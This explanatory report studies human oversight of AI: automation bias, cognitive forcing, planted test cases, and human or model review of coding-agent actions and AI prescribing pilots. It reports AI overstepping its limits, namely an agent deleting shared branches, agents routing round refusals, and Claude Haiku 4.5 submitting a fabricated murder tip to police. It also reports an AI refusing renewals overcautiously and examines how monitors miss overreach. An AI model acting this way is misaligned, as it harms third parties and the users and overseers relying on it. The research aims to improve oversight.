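The Colorado child protection trial, in which children had fewer injuries when teams could see a risk score, is also the best test of whether to show a score at all. A laboratory study suggests that hiding a model's answers can make people less accurate when the model is right. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) compared participants who saw a model's top two answers to a question with others who worked on parts of the problem without seeing any. Of 122 questions on which the model had low confidence, it got 46 right. On those 46, people who saw its answers scored 25 percentage points higher than those who did not. The two groups did not differ significantly on the other 76.

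This is a sign of over-reliance, according to the study, because people who saw the answers gained nothing when the model was wrong and often adopted its mistakes. But hiding the answers also had a large downside. Averaged over all 122 questions, the 25 points come to about nine.

An employer can instead show the output but word it less forcefully. Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, gave 438 clinicians and 516 other people summaries of eight calls to a fictional crisis line, each about a man in a mental health emergency. For each call, participants chose between sending medical help and calling the police. The researchers varied the man's race and religion at random. Some participants got advice from a model the researchers had trained to suggest the police more often for Black or Muslim men.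 The advice was either an instruction to call for police help or a flag for risk of violence.

Without advice, participants showed no measurable bias. When a biased model gave instructions, the clinicians' odds of calling the police were about 1.5 times as high for Black men as for white men, and for Muslim men as for men whose religion the summary didn't mention. When the same model only raised flags, neither gap was significant. The next table shows how much the advice influenced people, with 1 meaning no effect.

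| How far advice pointing to the police raised the odds of calling them | Instruction, unbiased model | Instruction, biased model | Flag, unbiased model | Flag, biased model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 2.74 | 2.82 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| Other people | 2.87 | 3.82 | 1.18 | 0.99 |

The flags also reduced the influence of the unbiased model's advice. Neither model's flags had a measurable effect on non-clinicians, who may have avoided the bias simply by ignoring the system. The clinicians did better, since they gave some weight to the unbiased model and none to the biased one. Adam and colleagues suggest the clinicians may have noticed that the biased model recommended the police unreasonably often.

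Telling people that the machine makes mistakes can also help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports an experiment in which 175 students diagnosed an invented disease from pictures of tissue, with help from an AI that made systematic mistakes. Students who were told that the AI was wrong 20 per cent of the time followed less of its bad advice than those who were told that it was right 80 per cent of the time, although the two statements mean the same. They were also less likely to repeat its bias when they later worked alone. A supplier that advertises 99.98 per cent accuracy is using the kind of statement that made the students less careful.

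A general warning about errors and bias also helped. But in a further experiment, people who had read the warning and used the AI still made more mistakes than people who worked without it. The task was easy enough to do well alone, so there was little room for the AI to improve results. Vicente and Matute also cite earlier work by Kim and Song in which it made no difference whether the wording was "20 per cent wrong" or "80 per cent right".

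The evidence on showing people the AI's confidence is mixed. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), seeing confidence levels helped people follow the AI more when it was right and less when it was wrong. Vaccaro's team pooled experiments and found no significant benefit.

### Explanations that persuade

Explaining alerts to workers had no clear benefit in either the pooled experiments or the study of retail fraud analysts. Explanations should make mistakes easier to spot, because a worker can check the reasons for an alert as well as its conclusion. But they also make advice more persuasive, whether or not it is right.

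Doctors seem to have the same difficulty even when they can check the sources. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians to answer 16 dermatology questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an AI's answer with extracts from guidelines, textbooks and case reports. They rated whether each source supported the AI's answer and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

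| Situation | Physician thought a source supported the AI | Physician thought no source did |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, physician wrong at first | 93 of 121 switched to the right answer (77%) | 17 of 50 switched (34%) |
| AI wrong, physician right at first | 8 of 23 kept the right answer (35%) | 23 of 25 kept it (92%) |

Paying attention to the sources was sensible. When most of the physicians rating a question found a supporting source, the AI was right 93 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent when they did not. The habit failed badly, but only when a source seemed to support a wrong answer. Everyone in the study saw sources, so the study can't show that the sources caused the mistakes. A physician who already found an answer convincing may have read them more generously. The bottom row also covers only 48 decisions.

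Other experiments had similar results. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, wrong suggestions misled people whether they came as a label alone, with written reasons or with highlighted text. Given only the label, tutors were wrong on 66 per cent of the questions that the AI got wrong, and members of the public on 75.5 per cent.

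Explanations may still help if they make checking easy. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) treats reliance as a choice between the effort of checking the AI's advice and the ease of accepting it. By that reasoning, a benefit officer would gain little from a list of the factors that raised a score, but could more easily check a flag that named the employer and the week in which the wages did not match.

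Giving people only part of an explanation can also make them think. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two experiments, one with 264 people looking for the shortest path through a network and one with 210 correcting spelling and grammar. Participants who got a partial explanation relied less on wrong suggestions.

### Deciding first

Designers can also delay the machine's answer until the worker has had time to form a view, a technique known as cognitive forcing. Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested it on 199 people in the United States, who looked at pictures of meals and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI picked the right one 75 per cent of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation at once. Others either had to choose first and could then revise their choice, had to wait 30 seconds for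 the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it. These three delays did about equally well, so the table combines them.

| Result | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Suggestion delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The delay helped people resist wrong suggestions, though they still did much worse on those questions than people with no AI. It did not significantly improve their overall results because they also rejected more correct suggestions. The figures imply that accuracy fell from about 72 to 67 per cent when the AI was right. Since the delay raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 5 when the AI was right, it would improve overall accuracy only if the AI was wrong more than about one time in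 five. This rough estimate suggests that forced pauses suit unreliable systems best. An employer with a very accurate system would need another reason to use them, such as avoiding the harm done by a wrongful stop.

People handled wrong suggestions best with the designs they liked and trusted least. The delays were also more helpful to people who enjoy hard thinking, who were already better at the task. Communications of the ACM quotes a researcher who expects professionals in high-stakes work to tolerate such obstacles better than consumers, who usually abandon systems that demand effort.

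A later test was less encouraging. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plan for a writing task and the resulting draft. Some had to identify the plan's assumptions, some considered what would happen if a step changed, and some did both. Identifying assumptions led people to accept fewer faulty plans than the "what if" questions did, but neither exercise was significantly better than no exercise. Participants still found the "what if" questions more helpful.

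Cognitive forcing came from medicine and aviation, and it has also failed there when no AI was involved. *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023), a study of how eye doctors view such measures, cites a 2014 controlled trial in which cognitive forcing did not reduce bias in diagnosis. The study's title suggests that doctors feel too busy for the extra work.

The best test of order with professionals found little difference. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, randomly assigned 70 American doctors to see an AI's analysis of written cases either before or after giving their own. Doctors who saw the AI first scored 85 per cent and those who saw it second scored 82 per cent, which could be due to chance. Doctors using conventional resources scored 75 per cent. On the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the AI first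 scored about nine points higher than those who saw it second. This gives some support to the idea that the Colorado teams benefited from seeing the score before making up their minds. But the trial was too small to detect a modest difference overall, and its AI was accurate, so seeing it early carried little risk.

Having the doctor go first also affected the AI, which was shown the doctor's answers before giving its own. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48 per cent of the time when the doctor had gone first, and 3 per cent of the time otherwise. Software that is shown the worker's opinion first gives a less independent second opinion, as a colleague would.

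Requiring workers to give a reason is another way to make them stop and think, but employers usually require one only for overrides. Requiring one for following an alert too would end that imbalance. There seems to be no trial of this, and the earlier payoff example suggests it would not be enough on its own. If following an alert took as much paperwork as overriding it, the guard's expected loss from following would rise from 1.6 to 2.6, still well below the 5 for overriding.

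### Feedback and test cases

Workers often learn how an alert turned out only if they acted on it. Telling them the outcomes of past alerts could therefore teach them to avoid acting on false alerts but not to avoid dismissing correct ones.

There is little evidence that feedback helps. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, by Shaw and Nave, reports experiments in which people worked with an AI that was sometimes wrong. According to a summary by Shimabukuro (2026), they rejected 20 per cent of its faulty answers normally and 42.3 per cent when they could earn money for being right. Even with both payment and feedback, they were 44 percentage points less accurate when the AI was wrong than when it was right. The summary does not separate the effects of feedback and payment, and no trial seems to have tested feedback alone on frontline workers.

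Inserted test cases avoid the problem of missing outcomes, because the employer knows the right answer to each one. Airports have used them for years in baggage screening. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that software adds stored X-ray images of guns, knives or bombs to the images of real bags. Real threats are so rare that screeners might otherwise stop expecting them. Many countries require the practice, and airports also use it to identify screeners who miss too many of the added images.

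An employer whose alerts are mostly right would insert known false ones, because workers come to overlook them. Adding known true alerts as well makes it possible to estimate how often the real alerts are wrong. Suppose a fraud office adds 100 known false alerts and 100 known true ones to a reviewer's queue, and she accepts 30 of the false ones and 90 of the true ones. Her estimated error rate on false alerts is 30 per cent, with a margin of error from about 22 to 40 per cent. If she had accepted 6 of 20 false alerts instead, the margin would run from about 15 to 52 per cent, too wide to tell a good reviewer from a poor one.

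Now suppose she also accepts 480 of 1,000 real alerts. If *t* is the share of real alerts that are correct, then

0.9 × *t* + 0.3 × (1 − *t*) = 0.48

which gives *t* = 0.3. About 300 of the real alerts were correct and 700 were false. She accepted 270 of the correct ones and 210 of the false ones, so 44 per cent of the cases she passed on were mistakes. The office can work this out without investigating a single real case.

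The estimate is reliable only if the test cases resemble real alerts. If the real false alerts are more convincing than the planted ones and she accepts 45 per cent of them, the same 480 acceptances mean that only about 7 per cent of the real alerts were correct and that she passed on 420 mistakes instead of 210. Riz à Porta and colleagues note that the test images used at airports sometimes look unrealistic, which could make the tests less effective.

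Researchers have found a way to make planted errors hard to notice. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study in which they moved 30 per cent of an AI's breast cancer ratings by one category without telling the six radiologists who used them. An employer could plant such errors in old cases, where nobody would act on the result. In a live queue, the software would have to reveal the test as soon as the worker decided, before a guard approached a customer or a benefit office stopped a payment.

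## People who approve the actions of AI agents

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to carry out a task in steps, such as editing files, running commands or sending messages. Many agents pause before some of these steps until a person approves them. Like a guard or a caseworker, this person has to accept or reject a machine's proposals, but receives them far more often, and each one concerns the machine's own next action. The best evidence comes from programmers who use coding agents.

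### Judging one step of a long task

*How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes some mishaps that Anthropic's staff had with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. In one, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code). The agent found matching branches on a shared server and issued a command to delete them. The command was technically sound, but the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine. To catch this, an approver has to compare the command with what the user wanted, which the command does not show.

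An agent can also stay within its permissions at every step and still do more than the task required, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions. A guard who dismisses an alert is finished with it, but many agents respond to a refusal by looking for another way to do the job. One practitioner refused several requests and then could not tell whether the agent's new approach was still within the limit.

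Some approval requests are too unclear for users to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request had not explained what the action would do (some reports involved both). For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. Because the study only covers reported accidents, it can't measure how often approval prevents one.

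The approver is usually also the person who wants the work done. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that users often cannot manage both pursuing a goal and overseeing the agent at the same time.

### How often people say yes

Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company's earlier article put the figure at 93 per cent. Most requests are for safe commands, so a high approval rate does not prove that people approve without reading, just as Poland's low override rate did not prove that counsellors had given up. If only 1 in 200 requests were harmful, a perfect approver would still accept 99.5 per cent.

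Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts work, which is a more telling comparison. A plan is easier to judge than a single command because it describes the whole task in ordinary language. But people can also reject a safe plan because they prefer a different approach, so the gap between the rejection rates for plans and commands does not reflect attention alone.

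Many users avoid approval requests. By June 2026, about half of command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule letting it run some commands without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost any code. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. *Let the Agent Do It?* cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver instead of growing trust.

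Experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt more often. In an Anthropic study published in February 2026, summarised by jc-aiwiki, users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals about 20 per cent of the time, compared with over 40 per cent for users with at least 750. The rate of interruptions rose from 5 to about 9 per cent. The study, reposted by The Greek Courier as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), attributes the drop in approvals to accumulating trust but notes that some users may have been changing a default setting they disliked. People who found the agent unreliable may also have stopped using it before reaching 750 sessions.

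More interruptions could mean that experienced users watch the agent closely, or that interrupting is the only way left to correct it. An interruption can also come too late, for example after the agent has deleted a file. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers, proposes that people who rely on interrupting read individual requests less carefully, but does not test this.

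### One dangerous command

To measure how well people catch a harmful request, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and told them only that it was a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, rejected it. Anthropic's automatic reviewer, a language model that checks the agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent.

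Testers rejected about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. This looks like alarm fatigue, although hasty testers may also have reached their 50th request sooner than careful ones.

The testers worked in an artificial environment and had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than programmers at work. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, which it used to justify making automatic review the default. But the gap is so large that more careful testers would probably have only narrowed it.

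These testers would also have added little to the software. They caught 6 of the 116 commands that it missed, so the two together would have stopped 943 of 1,053, or 89.6 per cent, compared with 89.0 per cent for the software alone. If the testers' errors had been independent of the software's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. Some commands seem to have been hard for both, as with lookalike faces.

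Human approvers did much better in an independent experiment. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people without a software background as they supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as unwanted spending or deletions, went beyond what the user had asked for. The table shows approximate blocking rates, calculated from the published counts and differences.

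| Arrangement | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|
| A person approves each action | 60% |
| A model reviews each action | 54% |
| A person sets rules in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") | 40% |

Participants in this experiment read only 18 requests, and more than a third were for unrequested actions. Anthropic's test hid a single dangerous command among many ordinary ones. That rarity may partly explain the difference in results, since people comparing faces also miss more of whatever is rare. But the participants and tasks differed too, and everyday purchases are easier to understand than shell commands.

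The rules helped less than expected because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved most of the resulting requests. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went through in this group. The rules cut the average number of requests from 18 to about 11, but fewer requests did not make people more careful. Perhaps they assumed that setting the rules had already protected them.

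### Which earlier findings should apply

Some of the findings from shops, police forces and benefit offices now have direct support from people who supervise agents. Others are still analogies.

| Earlier finding | Should it apply to agents? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| When real cases are rare, even a low false alert rate produces many false alerts | Yes | Arithmetic |
| Attention falls after many alerts | Probably | Measured by one supplier |
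| People miss rare targets | Probably | Fits the two experiments, which were not designed to compare this |
| A machine's verdict shifts human judgment | Probably | Analogy |
| Workers correct errors when they have information the machine lacks | Yes for the user's wishes, less so for technical effects | Mostly analogy |
| Workers avoid overrides that cost them time or blame | Partly, since refusing takes one click but delays the work | Analogy |
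| People need feedback to improve | Probably | Analogy |

An agent's recommendation may sway an approver more than an alert would, because the agent can write a fluent argument for the specific action it proposes. Physicians who had the right answer usually abandoned it when they thought a source supported the AI's wrong one. They could read that source, but an approver may have only the agent's explanation.

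People who approve an agent's actions could get better feedback than most frontline workers when the harm is obvious. A programmer will quickly notice if the code stops working, but may never find out that they approved sending confidential data to an outside service.

Expertise matters more as agents take on work that their users could not do themselves. Allegheny's child protection screeners could make up for faulty scores because they knew how to read the original records. Someone who asks an agent to write a program in an unfamiliar language knows what the program is for but cannot tell whether a command is safe. The pooled experiments on people working with AI suggest that such a person would often make the system's decisions worse, though most of those experiments did not involve agents.

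### Replacing the approver with software

The automatic reviewer in Claude Code first applies a quick filter that errs towards blocking, then reasons more carefully about anything the filter flags. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. In Anthropic's tests, the reviewer was worse at catching overreach when it also received the explanations and the output of the agent's tools. Human approvers might also do better if they read the command before the agent's reasons for it.

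In March 2026 the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 actions from ordinary work. It missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, but with so few cases the true figure could be from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that the company examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it, which the user is best placed to confirm or deny.

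At these rates, if an agent makes 200 requests a day and one is harmful, the system would block about 0.8 safe actions and 0.8 harmful ones each day. Half of the blocks would therefore be mistakes. These mistakes are tolerable because the agent usually tries something else, whereas a false alert in a shop can lead staff to eject a customer. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system goes back to asking the user.

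Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with automatic review. This evidence is weaker than the experiment's, because users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work.

Other developers have involved people more selectively. Amazon's agent service can ask for a simple confirmation or hand control to the person, who can change the action's details, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). GitHub's Copilot CLI and OpenAI's Codex let users approve an action once or for longer. Longer approval saves clicks but also covers later commands the user has not seen.

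### Two hundred requests a day

Suppose an agent makes 200 requests a day, one of them harmful, and the approver has time to read only 20 carefully. Suppose too that the approver catches a harmful request 90 per cent of the time when reading carefully and 5 per cent when glancing, the latter being roughly the rate of Anthropic's testers late in a session.

If she reviews all 200, she reads an arbitrary tenth properly and glances at the rest. Her chance of catching the harmful request is

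0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.135

or 13.5 per cent. Alternatively, software ranks the requests by risk, she reads the top 20 carefully, and the other 180 go ahead without her. Her chance is then 0.9 × *r*, where *r* is the probability that the harmful request is in the top 20.

| Quality of the ranking (*r*) | Caught by reading the riskiest 20 | Caught by reviewing all 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, no better than chance | 9% | 13.5% |
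| 15% | 13.5% | 13.5% |
| 50% | 45% | 13.5% |
| 90% | 81% | 13.5% |

Even a mediocre ranking beats reviewing everything, because it only has to put the harmful request in the top 20 more than 15 per cent of the time. If the reviewer's glances caught 20 per cent of harmful requests instead of 5, the threshold would be 30 per cent. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires and similarly concludes that sending a person every action can be less safe than sending only some of them. It did not test this on people.

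The example assumes that she will read the 20 requests carefully, which Yan's participants did not reliably do with their shorter list. A better ranking should make this easier, since up to 1 in 20 of the requests she reads is harmful, instead of 1 in 200. The ranking would also miss harm that builds up over a series of harmless-looking steps, because none of them would reach the top 20. She could catch some of that harm by reviewing the plan beforehand and the result afterwards.

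Measuring how good the ranking is would take a long time with real cases alone. If *r* is 50 per cent and she also carefully reads two random requests a day from the other 180, then about once in 200 days she will find a harmful one that the ranking missed. Planting harmful requests would make the measurement much faster.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes how Utah is phasing out human approval of an AI's decisions. On 5 October 2026, the company Nolla Health announced a pilot in which AI can issue an adult's first acne prescription after a questionnaire and a face scan.

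| Stage | What physicians do |
|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| Up to 500 patients | The AI prescribes directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| After that | A physician reviews a 10 per cent sample each month and every case with a side effect or an escalation |

The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) runs for 12 months. The company needs 95 per cent agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval to advance. The agreement forbids the company to disclaim liability for harm in its terms of service, so the reviewing physician should be less exposed to blame than many frontline workers.

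The first 100 patients can reveal a bad system but are too few to establish that a good one is safe. If physicians agree with 95 of 100 prescriptions, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 89 to 98 per cent. If none of the 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate of such events could still be as high as 3 per cent. If none of 500 does, it could still be as high as about 0.6 per cent. And if acne treatment is low-risk, as the company says, a bad system might also treat 500 patients without a serious event.

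Physicians' agreement with the AI is more informative if they decide on a treatment before they see its choice, because people judging faces shifted their judgments towards whatever label they saw. Before it stops requiring advance approval, the state could require physicians to decide first for at least some patients and include fictional cases in which the right answer is not to prescribe. It could also count harmless disagreements, such as preferring another cream, separately from dangerous ones, such as thinking the patient does not have acne.

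In an earlier Utah pilot, the agreement rate depended on how agreement was counted. The company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions, and its own physicians agreed with 91 per cent of the renewals the AI recommended, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. A second physician reviewed the cases where the first disagreed, which raised the share of recommended renewals that at least one physician found appropriate to 97 per cent. Only the higher figure would pass Nolla's 95 per cent test. Physicians also considered 31 per cent of the AI's refusals overly cautious. Doctronic says it can tune the system to approve more renewals, but the agreement rate might then change.

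The Utah Department of Commerce sets a stricter test for a third company, Legion, requiring more than 98 per cent agreement on its first 250 requests and more than 99 per cent on the next 1,000.

Moving from reviewing every action to reviewing a sample requires evidence that errors are rare and that patients can recover from them, because a sample misses most mistakes. Suppose the AI treats 1,000 patients a month and gets 10 wrong. A 10 per cent sample would find one of these errors on average, and in about a third of months it would find none. Sampling can show that a system is getting worse, but it can't protect individual patients the way advance approval does.

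In a letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected to Doctronic's pilot, which had gone live without the board's advice, and recommended suspending it immediately. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) complained that staged pilots turn continuous human review into occasional review. Staged pilots are designed to do this, so the dispute is about how much evidence the state should collect before reducing review. Utah's AI office has since set up a joint working group with the board.

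### AI as the first checker

AI can also review alerts before they reach a frontline worker, as it already does at some banks. Suppose an AI checker reviewed the alerts from the crowd in which facial recognition raised 9 true alerts and 10 false ones, and it accepted 95 per cent of the true alerts and rejected 90 per cent of the false ones. About 8.6 true alerts and one false one would remain, so the share of alerts that were true would rise from 47 to 90 per cent. The guard would get half as many alerts, but he might stop looking for false ones because they would be rare.

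It is uncertain whether an AI model could reach those rates on faces, because models still make basic visual mistakes. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of intuitive visual reasoning, models misidentified an object, a person or someone's role 181 times on their first attempts, and 147 times when they could work as agents on the same tasks. The test did not measure face matching, which would need its own trial with real alerts. An employer could also run the check several times and send any alert with differing answers to a person.

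A person would be most useful as a second checker if the AI's mistakes were easy for people to spot. *MaRiO* (2026), a test that requires combining views from several positions, gives some evidence that they are. Its 81 questions include 60 that every human participant got right, and the model Gemini 2.5 Pro got 19 of those wrong (32 per cent). It got 10 of the other 21 wrong (48 per cent). The paper concludes that people and the model fail on largely different questions, but the model's higher error rate on the questions people found hard shows some overlap. Newer models may make different mistakes.

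AI can produce false alerts as well as check them. On 18 July 2026, during an automated test, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled out a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Sinkewicz (2026) covered the incident under the headline *Anthropic's Claude AI fabricates eyewitness account, submits false murder tip*. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model had been assigned to make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out.

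Police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, almost twelve weeks later. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached investigators, who therefore wasted no time on it. But a spam filter strict enough to block every invented tip would probably also discard some tips from real witnesses, and the police would not know which ones.

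Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting a sensitive form on a real website among four kinds of unintended action. It describes the real-world impact of the cases found as minimal. The Philadelphia tip, a murder tip sent to the police during a test, is a good example of an action that deserves human approval, because it affected people outside the test and nobody could be sure of undoing it. An approver would not have needed technical knowledge to see that the tip should not be sent.

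### Whether to drop routine approval

There is a strong case for dropping step-by-step approval in routine coding work. In the largest test, people caught about one dangerous command in seven, and adding human review to the software barely improved on the software alone. Approvals also interrupt work and lead users to switch off protection, which is worse than review by either people or software. An employee kept mainly to click "approve" may also be blamed for harm they had little chance of preventing.

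One reason to keep human approval is that the evidence against it comes from only one supplier's product. Yan's participants also did slightly better than the model at reviewing the same kinds of action. Human approval helps where the software is weak, in judging whether the user really agreed to something. An agent and an automatic reviewer built on similar models may share other weaknesses. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

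It makes sense to let software handle actions that are easy to undo, and to save human approval for plans and for actions that are irreversible or affect other people. *From Delegation to Action Approval* suggests supporting this with features such as restore points that let users undo an agent's work and approval requests that preview an action's effects. It also leaves open whether previews improve decisions or only make approvers more confident.

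Applying this to frontline work requires caution, because a programmer who approves a bad command often suffers the consequences. But when a benefit office lets an agent suspend payments, the harm falls on claimants, who had no say in how much their cases would be checked. The office might find it easy to reverse a suspension the following month, but a claimant could miss the rent in the meantime.
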